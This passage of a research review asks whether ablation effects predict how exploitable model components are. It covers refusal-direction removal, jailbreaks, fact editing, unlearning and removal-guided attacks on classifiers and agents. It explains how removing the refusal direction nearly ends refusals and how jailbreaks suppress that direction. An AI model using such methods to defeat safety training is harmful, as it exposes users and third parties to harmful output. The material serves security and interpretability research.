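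A counterweight of this kind also compensates for misdirection, and in the example it does so twice as strongly for a reversed signal as for a missing one. Compensation alone therefore does not explain why an attack would succeed where removal fails, which complicates the idea that networks compensate for removal but pass misdirection on.

A threshold could explain it. For example, a model might refuse whenever some internal score is above zero, and that score, after all compensation, might be 1.5 + 2λ. The intact model (λ = 1) scores 3.5. Removing the signal (λ = 0) lowers the score to 1.5, and the model still refuses. Reversing the signal (λ = −1) lowers it to −0.5, and the model complies. A researcher who counts refusals would report that removal had no effect, even though it lowered the score half as much as the successful attack did. Measuring the probability of refusal would reveal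 this effect and would be easy to add to an experiment like Srivastava and Panda's.

The scale also shows how misleading zero ablation can be. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so its neutral value is 4. On a true statement, setting the output to zero corresponds to λ = −4, a reversal four times as large as a swap with the false version. On a false statement, it corresponds to λ = 4 and strengthens the correct signal. An average over both kinds of statement would combine damage with help. Beyond a full reversal, the responses level off, so the straight line no longer predicts them.

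Ahmad and colleagues tested no attacks. Their results come from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer, apart from a check on a GPT-2 circuit. It is an open question whether the parts involved in refusing a harmful request behave the same way.

### Removing the refusal direction

In other experiments, removal has a very large effect on the behaviour that attackers want to change. Researchers find a model's refusal direction by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. This direction is a pattern across many neurons that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. Almost any part of the network can add to it, so it is not a component like a neuron or an attention head, but researchers can remove it and leave everything else in place.

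Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removed it from twelve models with 1 billion parameters each. Three pretraining runs on the same data produced three base models, and each base model went through the same safety training four separate times, with the examples in a different order each time. They sampled 20 answers to every prompt and measured the share that were not refusals. Some prompts were plain harmful requests, and others were jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around safety training.

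| Average share of answers that were not refusals | Intact models | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.264 | 0.941 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.489 | 0.963 |

On plain requests, the share at least doubled in every model. As a control, Chang and colleagues removed a random direction from three of the models, which changed the share by at most 0.025. The answers also stayed coherent after the refusal direction was removed, so the removal had not simply broken the models.

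Removing this direction is itself an attack for anyone who can edit the weights. Attacking through prompts alone is weaker, because no prompt is guaranteed to cancel the direction completely. With the jailbreaks, the models still refused about half the time, while removing the direction almost ended refusals even on requests without a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks also appear to act on the same direction. All twelve models tended to refuse jailbreak prompts less often when the prompts produced less activity along the refusal direction, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. Removal and attack therefore appear to exploit the same weakness to different degrees, although a correlation does not prove that the lower activity caused the failures. Refusal feature adversarial training, a defence proposed in 2024, relies on this connection. It removes the refusal direction during training as a stand-in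 for attacks, so that the model learns to refuse without it.

The two removals differ greatly in scope, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those for the safety heads. Zeroing 20 heads in LLaMA leaves 1,004 heads and every MLP block still able to signal refusal. Removing the direction blocks that signal from all of them at once, so little self-repair is possible. If so, removal effects are a better guide to exploitability when the removed part is a bottleneck with no substitute. The two teams used different models, so this remains a conjecture until someone tests both removals in the same model.

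The judge, an automated refusal classifier, overstated the jailbreaks' success. Chang and colleagues compared its labels with their own and found that it often counted refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance. Correcting for this lowered the averages for the intact models from 0.46–0.51 to 0.27–0.30. They audited only intact models, so there is no matching correction for the figures after removal. A response can also avoid refusing without giving harmful help.

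### Image classifiers

Researchers made this comparison earlier in image recognition, where the first study found that the results of removal and attack agreed. The networks contain convolutional layers, in which small filters called kernels scan the image, each producing one channel of output. Pravin and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, removed the kernels in the first layer of a network one at a time. They labelled a kernel fragile if accuracy without it fell below the average for the layer. They then made adversarial images with a standard one-step attack and measured how much each kernel's output changed.

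The fragile kernels made up 37% of the layer, but in about 89% of the test images their outputs changed more, on average, than those of the other kernels. The paper's results section reports this finding for handwritten digits, while its conclusion reports it for small colour photographs. After longer training, weak attacks disturbed the two groups more evenly.

Pravin and colleagues measured how much the attack disturbed each kernel, not how much harm it did through that kernel. Later layers might dampen a large disturbance or amplify a small one. Kernel size may explain much of the agreement. A kernel with large weights produces a larger output, so removing it tends to do more harm, and the same change in the image also moves its output further. The earlier algebra predicts matching rankings in this case, because how far an attacker can move a kernel's output grows in step with that output's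 ordinary variation.

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the harm by running a clean image through the network but replacing the outputs of chosen first-layer channels with those from the attacked version of the image. In a classifier of small photographs with 16 first-layer channels, replacing one set of three channels reduced accuracy by 98%, while most other sets of three had little effect. The same channels were the most damaging under three kinds of attack. Channels with larger kernels were generally more vulnerable, which supports the explanation based on size.

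Replacing any one channel reduced accuracy by at most 19%. Replacing three together did much more damage than these separate effects would suggest, since they add up to at most 57%. Attacks, like removals, can therefore look less harmful when researchers test one component at a time. Coppola and Lee took their substituted values from attacks on the whole network, so an attacker who optimised the values for the three channels could do at least as much damage.

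In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked neurons in the last convolutional layer, also by comparing their values on clean and attacked images. In the networks they studied, each class score is a weighted sum of these neurons' outputs, so the earlier algebra for weighted sums applies.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 for the class "dog" and outputs 0 on pictures of cats. Removing it has no effect on those pictures, but an attack that raises its output to 3 raises the "dog" score by 6. Li and colleagues' display separates neurons that an attack excites from those it suppresses. Removal can give a reasonable idea of the damage from suppression, since silencing a neuron has the same effect as zeroing it, but it doesn't show the damage an attack can do by activating a neuron that is otherwise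 inactive.

### How few parts and models these tests cover

Srivastava and Panda zeroed 20 heads in each of three chat models, Wagle and colleagues zeroed three features at a time in another, and Chang and colleagues removed one direction from each of twelve small models. The image studies concentrated on the first or last convolutional layer. None of these experiments ranked all the components of a network by both removal effect and exploitability, so they can't be used to estimate how often a component that has little effect when removed is still a serious weakness. The language models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may spread the same work across more components.

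This design can still show that a low removal effect does not make a group of components safe. It would do so if removing the group changed nothing but controlling the same group's outputs changed the answer. The safety heads would be an example if the substitution test succeeded. A failed attack is harder to interpret because a different attack might succeed. The main attack on Gemma succeeded on 1% of requests, but a version aimed at every head succeeded on two of the ten requests in the preliminary trial.

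Results from a single trained model may also not carry over to another model trained in the same way. Chang and colleagues compared 150 models from 75 pretraining runs to measure how closely pairs of models agreed on which jailbreak prompts worked. The average correlation was 0.984 for pairs from the same pretraining run. It was 0.811 for pairs from separate runs on the same data, only slightly above the 0.779 for pairs trained on different data. The most successful jailbreak template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

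Removal had more consistent effects across the twelve models in which Chang and colleagues tested it, as long as they used each model's own refusal direction. The direction from one pretraining run had almost no effect in a model from another run unless they first aligned the two models' internal coordinates. A study of one model could therefore find a large removal effect that is typical of models trained the same way, but a ranking of attacks that is mostly specific to that model.

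## Causal tracing compared with where a model can be rewritten

Researchers who edit facts in language models first estimate which layers store a fact, then overwrite it at different layers and check whether the estimate matches where the edits succeed. An edit only approximates an attack by someone who can change the weights, and this research measured whether edits succeeded, not how much harm an attacker could do. But it compared the estimates with edit success layer by layer for hundreds of facts, which the experiments on safety heads and image kernels did not do.

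### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence as it stands, and the researchers save its internal state at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).
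2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the sentence describes, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one layer and one token they put back the state from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The score of the restored state, called its indirect effect, is

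P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run).

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced an almost identical sentence in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4, or 43% of the drop caused by the noise.

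Meng and colleagues averaged the scores over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes its name.

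### What edit success means

To test this conclusion, Meng and colleagues designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes a new fact into the MLP block of one chosen layer. They treat the block's second weight matrix as a memory in which a pattern of neuron activity, the key, retrieves an output, the value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME records the key that the name "Space Needle" produces. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it. It adjusts the matrix so that this key retrieves this value, while changing what other keys retrieve as little as possible.

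The search is a form of substitution, and the change to the weights makes it permanent for sentences about the Space Needle.

Hase and colleagues measured edit success mainly with a rewrite score, the gain in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible gain. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

### Tracing scores and edit success in GPT-J

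Hase and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false replacement. They kept 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together, one token at a time. The middle layer's tracing score was the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of full recovery. They also used ROME to try to overwrite each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers.

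Facts with high tracing scores at a layer were generally no easier to overwrite there, so the scores were a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J because of average tracing results, the correlation between tracing score and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average rewrite score of 99%. The average was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

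Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing score alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing score to the choice of layer raised the total by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

That last figure makes the case against tracing look stronger than it is. Edits succeeded at almost every layer except the last, so there was little variation for a tracing score to explain. A better test is whether the edited model also gives the new answer to a reworded prompt. On that test, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation. Most of it was still unexplained, but adding the tracing score explained just 2.4 percentage points more.

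The result also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset. Most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. They also replaced tracing with a form of zero ablation, in which they set the MLP outputs of five layers to zero at the subject's tokens and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. The size of this drop had almost no correlation with edit success at any layer.

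### Attempts to recover a link

The mismatch might have arisen because replacing a fact is a different task from restoring one, so Hase and colleagues tried four more tasks, some closer to what tracing does. They used ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads an edit over five layers), and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five.

| Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variation explained by layer |
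|---|---|
| Replace the true answer with a false one | 0.2 points |
| Produce the answer the model gave in the corrupted run | 1.5 points |
| Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

The last task most resembles causal tracing, because it uses the same noisy input and the same target, and it showed the strongest link between tracing scores and editing success. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing scores. The weak result for making the true answer less likely is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most in erasing it.

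### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that earlier or later layers add. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well.

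This fits the earlier algebra for weighted sums. Someone who can rewrite weights can shift the output of almost any layer enough to change the answer, so edit success barely varies between layers even though tracing scores differ.

The explanation remains a hypothesis. Later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a new signal enters. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of layer order to argue that middle layers are interchangeable, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study to point out that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage.

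The results mean that a low tracing score or removal effect does not make a layer safe from an attacker with write access. They are weak evidence about attackers who can only send prompts, because a prompt cannot set a layer's output to the value ROME finds. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual statements, in two models with at most 6 billion parameters each.

### Later tests of editing and unlearning

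Tracing may still be useful for choosing one layer for all facts, rather than a different layer for each. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*) compared the layer that tracing selects with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On WikiBio, which requires longer biographical answers, edits at the traced layer got 68.9% of the new answer's tokens right in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma3-12B, while edits at the best single layer got 82.6% and 85.4%. On CounterFact, the gap in GPT-2 XL was much smaller, with 94.2% at the traced layer and 98.7% at the best one. Traced layers did better than randomly chosen ones, so tracing gives some guidance about depth, but trying each layer on a small sample of facts gives more.

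Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply to Hase and colleagues that localisation can help if it finds the right mechanism. They agree that editing the components chosen by causal tracing often works no better than editing the whole model. They argue this is because such methods favour components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and editing those leaves the fact in place. They instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's internal activity and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

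Guo and colleagues edited facts about 16 or 64 athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then asked about them in a multiple-choice format that the edits had not used. Models edited in the retrieval layers gave the new answer more often than models edited by any other method, by a margin of over 40%. The researchers then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Models whose edits were guided by tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited in the retrieval layers. The retraining test distinguished the methods only on the athlete task, because relearning on the other tasks was either too easy or too hard whichever components had been edited.

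Location may therefore matter more for how long a change lasts than for whether it works at first. That difference matters to a defender who wants to erase dangerous knowledge, but not to an attacker who needs a false answer only once.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, has found a similar mismatch. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make models forget invented facts about fictitious authors. They allowed updates to only 10% of the vectors that MLP blocks use to store information, and scored how well each model forgot the chosen facts while keeping the rest. In LLaMA3.1-8B, choosing the 10% at random scored 0.529, while three localisation methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo2-7B, the random choice scored 0.582 and the localisation methods between 0.508 and 0.542.

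Those methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues trained facts into a known 10% of the vectors. They then ran four unlearning methods on that region and on an equally large random region elsewhere. No difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3), so knowing exactly where the facts were gave no measurable advantage.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also planted information, personal details of invented people, in known weights, but found a benefit. They scored how well each method's changes singled out those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in a model with 1 billion parameters, the most precise existing method scored only 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights and scored 0.915.

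The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them again. The method that used information about the weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method was equally good at preventing leaks of phone and driver's licence numbers. The methods also used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole advantage. Lee and colleagues used the same objective in both regions, so theirs is the cleaner test of location, but they did not test whether the facts would return after further training.

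### Steering

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights, so it is closer to controlling a component's output than weight editing is. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, steered three models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is left or right of another. They ranked attention heads by activation patching, then used mean ablation to find the smallest top-ranked group whose removal eliminated at least 90% of the models' preference for the correct answer. These groups contained 1, 7 and 12 heads, at most about 1% of the heads in each language model. Steering them raised average accuracy by 7.9, 6.5 and 1.4 percentage points respectively. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains.

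The form of the intervention helps to explain why removal was a good guide here. The method changes a head's output h to

h + α⟨h − μ, v⟩v,

where μ is the head's average output and v is the direction, of length 1, that separates opposite answers. The term in angle brackets measures how far the output is from average along that direction. Setting α to −1 removes this deviation, which is mean ablation along v. Stöhr and colleagues set α to 2.75, which makes the deviation 3.75 times as large. Steering and removal are therefore the same intervention at different strengths, and a head that carries no signal gives either one nothing to act on. An attacker who could only amplify existing signals would face the same restriction.

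Randomly chosen attention heads can work as well as carefully selected ones when the edit is optimized. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully. They selected 16 of its 1,024 heads by training classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using each head's output. When they added a fixed vector to the outputs, the selected heads worked far better than random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). When they instead used training to find the best edit, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five matched the result of training the whole model, although none of those five had stood out in the original selection.

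Wang and Veitch chose heads by what a classifier could predict from them, not by the effect of removing them, so they did not test removal scores directly. Their comparison still shows that a weak intervention can make a few components look uniquely important. Because exploitability concerns the worst case, the optimised edits better represent an attacker who controls a head.

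## Attacks that choose targets by removal effect

Some attacks rank the parts of a system by removal effect and target the highest-ranked ones, on the assumption that these are also the most exploitable. How strongly a successful attack supports this assumption depends on what the researchers compared it with.

Suppose a system has ten components. Attacks through the component with the largest removal effect succeed 40% of the time, attacks through the fifth-ranked one succeed 90% of the time, and attacks through the other eight always fail. An attacker who targets the top-ranked component succeeds about three times as often as one who picks at random (13% on average), but misses the most exploitable component. Beating random choice shows that the ranking contains some information about exploitability. To check whether its order is right, researchers have to attack every component, including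 the low-ranked ones, which attackers who plant backdoors may prefer.

### Deleting words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers that treats each word of the input as a component. The attacker has only black-box access but can see the classifier's confidence in each label. TextFooler deletes one word at a time and records how much confidence in the correct label drops. If the deletion changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that drop.

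The attack then works down the ranking, replacing each word with the near-synonym that most disrupts the classifier's prediction without changing the sentence's meaning much, until the classifier makes a mistake. In one film review, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" was enough to cause a mistake.

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random instead of by rank, keeping the share of changed words the same. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained as a classifier.

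| Texts | Words changed | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after ranked attack | Accuracy after random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News articles | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

The limit on changed words came from the ranked attack, which stops as soon as it succeeds. This limit favored the ranked attack over the random one, so the enormous apparent difference between them may overstate the effect of ranking.

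*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) removed that limit. Each attack continued until it succeeded or had tried every word it was allowed to change, and all attacks used the same synonyms and rules. The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms taken from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The last column covers only reviews on which every method succeeded.

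| How the attack chose the next word | Success rate | Queries per success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% |
| Gradient (how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change in the word) | 33.2% | 55 | 6.2% |
| Effect of deleting the word | 33.7% | 189 | 6.9% |
| Effect of swapping in a placeholder for an unknown word | 33.2% | 187 | 6.5% |
| Placeholder effect multiplied by the gain from the best synonym | 35.3% | 259 | 4.4% |
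| Trying every synonym for every word at each step | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% |

Yoo and colleagues ran 15 such comparisons, using two models, three sets of texts and three sources of synonyms. Deletion beat random order in 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.7 percentage points. The advantage averaged 9.1 points with one source of synonyms, HowNet, and 0.9 points with the other two.

The order can have only a limited effect on success here, because the attack eventually tries every permitted word. It has more effect on the number of words the attack must change and the queries it needs. Deletion ranking reduced the share of changed words by about a sixth compared with random order, but it tripled the number of queries, since scoring a text takes one query per word. Deletion ranking worked better than random order except when the attack was allowed very few queries.

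The removal rankings also did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Calculating a gradient requires access to the model's internals, so deletion is a good substitute for attackers who don't have that access.

The last two rows of the table show how much information a removal score leaves out. Both methods test the actual replacement, either as well as or instead of the word's absence. Multiplying the placeholder effect by the gain from the best synonym raised the success rate in all 15 comparisons. The most extreme case was BERT on short film reviews with HowNet synonyms, where attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time with random order, 53.6% with the placeholder ranking and 73.6% with the combined ranking. Including the replacement's effect added 20 percentage points, about four times the 4.8 points that the placeholder ranking gained over random order.

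The combined score is a product, so a word with no removal effect ranks at the bottom even if replacing it with a synonym would do a lot of damage. The search in the last row doesn't have this problem and changed the fewest words, although part of its advantage comes from reassessing every word after each change.

Replacing a word with a synonym is also similar to deleting it, because both remove a word the classifier relied on, so the two measures are more likely to agree. Agreement is harder to get when deleting a word has no effect but a particular substitute is damaging. For example, deleting "simple" from a favourable review might not affect the classifier, while changing it to "simplistic" might make the review look negative.

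### Masking attention heads

In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) used masking to choose targets among BERT's 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Their method, HackAttend, masks one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how much the model's confidence falls. It then ranks the heads within a layer the same way. In the chosen head, it blocks about 1% of the attention links between words, starting with those that have the largest gradients. If the model's answer doesn't change, it moves on to the next head.

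An attacker would need control of the running model to do this, and Liong and colleagues present the method as a way to study models, not as a practical attack. It is useful here because they tested the choice of heads separately from the choice of links. The table gives the success rate for each combination, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Task | Random heads, random links | Ranked heads, random links | Random heads, gradient links | Ranked heads, gradient links |
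|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dialogues | 61.7% (76.4) | 64.6% (65.8) | 98.9% (20.0) | 98.9% (18.6) |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | 88.4% (39.9) | 88.8% (33.5) | 99.9% (8.3) | 99.9% (8.8) |
| Logical reasoning | 77.9% (61.2) | 77.6% (47.4) | 100% (5.5) | 100% (7.3) |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.6% (143.4) | 0.6% (143.6) | 27.3% (124.8) | 27.4% (123.6) |

Ranking the heads by masking made almost no difference to the success rate. With random links, it saved between 14% and 23% of the queries on three tasks and none on the fourth. With gradients, the attack needed slightly fewer queries on two tasks and slightly more on the other two. This is a weak result for a removal ranking, especially because the attack is also a form of masking, on a smaller scale, so the ranking and the attack should tend to agree.

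As with the word attacks, the order could not affect success much because the attack could try all 144 heads. Liong and colleagues also tried a version that stopped after the top six heads in each of the top six layers. Success fell by less than eight percentage points on the first three tasks, but from 27.4% to 10.2% on film reviews. More than 60% of the successful attacks on film reviews therefore needed heads outside the 36 that ranked highest. Without a matching test on 36 random heads, it is unclear how much the ranking helped on any task.

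They also found that attacks succeeded most often in the last layer on three of the tasks, and concluded that this layer is particularly sensitive. But HackAttend starts with the highest-ranked layers and stops at the first success, so it attacks lower-ranked layers less often. Counting successes by layer therefore can't test whether the ranking is right.

### Randomising moments and agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to earn reward, for example by winning a game. Switching the agent off would usually end the game, so researchers replace its actions with random ones. This resembles resample ablation because the agent still acts, but its actions no longer depend on what it observes.

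In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to individual steps in a game. They trained a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at as many steps as possible while keeping the final reward close to normal. The steps it does not randomize count as important. They then attacked the top 10% of steps in 500 games and compared the results with those of attacks guided by three other rankings.

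In Pong, the attack guided by StateMask cut the agent's win rate by 84.9 percentage points, compared with 63.0 for the next best ranking. A ranking based on the agent's estimate of its prospects cut it by only 0.4 points, so timing matters. The advantage was much smaller in Connect 4, where the win rate fell by 35.4 points against 33.3. The main comparison did not include attacks at random or low-ranked steps.

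Pong also shows why the low-ranked steps would be worth attacking. While the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, a few random movements do little harm, because they partly cancel out and the paddle can return in time. An attacker who controlled the same steps could move the paddle steadily to the far edge, perhaps too far to return in time. Cheng, Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which may miss important steps whose good and bad effects on the reward offset each other.

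Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, extended the approach to teams. Their method, EMAI, learns which agents' actions it can randomise at each step without changing the team's reward, and ranks the other agents as more important. They attacked the top-ranked agent at every step by adding noise to its observations, then repeated the attack using rankings from three other methods, including StateMask. The table shows how much reward the team lost in each game, though the reward scales differ between games.

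| Task | Loss with EMAI | Loss with the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle, mixed units | 0.68 | 0.19–0.25 |
| StarCraft battle, 27 units against 30 | 1.41 | 0.35–0.48 |
| StarCraft battle, eight units | 1.43 | 0.41–0.53 |
| Football, counter-attack | 4.45 | 3.16–3.45 |
| Football, three attackers against one defender and a keeper | 2.30 | 1.34–1.89 |
| Navigation, "spread" | 23.57 | 17.54–18.14 |
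| Navigation, "reference" | 7.18 | 5.09–6.24 |

Attacking the agent EMAI chose did the most damage in all seven tasks, with the largest relative advantage in the StarCraft battles. This is good evidence that EMAI ranks agents better than its rivals do, but it doesn't show how much better than chance the ranking is, because the attack experiment didn't include a randomly chosen target. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with random choice only in a separate test, which repeated the removal by randomising the top-ranked agent's actions. In that test, the rivals did about as well as random choice, or worse, in the battle with 27 units. If they were also no better than chance under attack, EMAI's loss of 1.41 in that battle is about three times what a random target would give.

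Noise is also a mild attack. It makes an agent act on inaccurate observations of the game, but nobody chooses the noise to produce the worst possible action. Random actions and noisy observations both disrupt an agent without directing it, so the agents whose random actions do the most damage are likely to be the ones whose noisy observations do the most damage. An attacker who directed an agent's actions could produce a different ranking of agents. Whether this happens is also an open question for teams of language-model agents.

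Attackers with full access to a system can choose targets using gradients instead of removal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an attack on robot controllers that uses gradients to sort the values describing the robot's state into critical and redundant ones. The attack weights critical values by β and redundant ones by 1 − β, with β between 0 and 1. Because neither weight is zero, the attack can still use a value that the sorting misjudged.

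### Ranking features by the smallest successful attack

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, compared removal rankings with attacks more directly. They studied explanations of a classifier's decisions, which rank features of the input, such as pixels or words, by importance. Researchers usually check these explanations by removing the top features and measuring how far the model's score falls. Hsieh and colleagues instead measured the smallest change to a set of features S that alters the decision:

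ε(S) = the smallest size of δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ = 0 outside S,

where x is the input, f(x) the model's decision and δ the change. Exploitability fixes what the attacker can do and asks for the greatest harm, while this measure fixes the harm and asks how little the attacker needs to change. A small ε(S) means that the features in S are highly exploitable.

For each ranking, they measured the required change for two attacks. The first could change only the top-ranked features, and the second only the rest. If a ranking is good, the first attack should succeed with a small change and the second should need a large one. The second attack tests the low-ranked parts, which the other experiments do not. Each figure below summarises the required change over a range of cut-offs between "top" and "rest", and can be compared only with others in its column.

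| Ranking | Digits: top | Digits: rest | Photographs: top | Photographs: rest | Text: top | Text: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 | 7.64 | 1.71 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 104.4 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 22.3 | 4.04 | 1.74 |
| Gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Chosen by attacking groups of features | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 | 2.41 | 2.13 |

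The features with the highest removal effects were much easier to attack than random ones on digits and text, but no easier on photographs. Removal effects were also a poor guide to which features an attacker could not use. Protecting the features with the highest effects, rather than random ones, increased the change needed for an attack through the remaining features by only 15% on digits, 24% on photographs and 2% on text. With the gradient ranking, the increases were 37%, 51% and 15%. The ranking in the last row did better still, but Hsieh and colleagues designed it to score well on these measures.

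The results of the removal and attack tests differed most clearly for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many groups of other features. On photographs, SHAP did best in the ordinary removal test, scoring 143 against 315 for random order, where lower is better. In the attack test, a successful attack through its top features needed a change of 60.0, slightly more than the 56.1 needed through random features. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the removal test rewards methods for picking meaningless pixels that happen to be vulnerable to changes. If so, those pixels must be vulnerable mainly to large changes, because small changes to them were no more effective than small changes elsewhere.

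Part of the disagreement comes from the value that replaces a removed feature. Researchers often remove a pixel from an image of a handwritten digit by setting it to black. The background is already black, so removing a background pixel has exactly zero effect. But an attacker can add white strokes there, and a few in the right place can turn a 2 into a 0, an 8 or a 9. The empty regions are therefore among the most exploitable parts of the image. Hsieh and colleagues' attack-based ranking highlighted these regions along with the strokes of the digit, while the removal rankings mostly highlighted the strokes.

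Whether a pixel ranking does better or worse than a random one can depend on the value used to replace the removed pixels. Hsieh and colleagues ranked pixels by setting each one to black, then tested the ranking by removing the top pixels in different ways. Lower scores were better. When they set the top pixels to black, the ranking scored 120, compared with 453 for a random ranking. When they set them to white, it scored 957, compared with 496 for a random ranking.

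*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that tests of this kind may use inputs unlike those the model normally receives. This is a fair criticism when the tests are used to explain ordinary behaviour, but it matters less for security, because an attacker can use unusual inputs.

Hsieh and colleagues estimated ε(S) by running attacks, so their figures are only upper limits on its true value. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) computes the measure with verification methods, which can prove that no change below a certain size will succeed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still uses this version for image classifiers.

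Attacking each feature separately would not have solved the problem either. Hsieh and colleagues built one ranking by adding whichever single pixel most reduced the change an attacker needed. On digits, attacks through its top pixels needed a change of 171.6, which was not much better than random and much worse than the 104.4 for the removal ranking. As with Coppola and Lee's image channels, testing parts one at a time missed their combined effect. Hsieh and colleagues got a better ranking, which lowered the change needed to 82.8, by scoring each pixel on its average contribution to many random groups. When an attacker can change several components at once, a fair test of a removal ranking therefore has to attack groups that mix high-ranked and low-ranked components.

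## Backdoors placed in parts whose removal changes little

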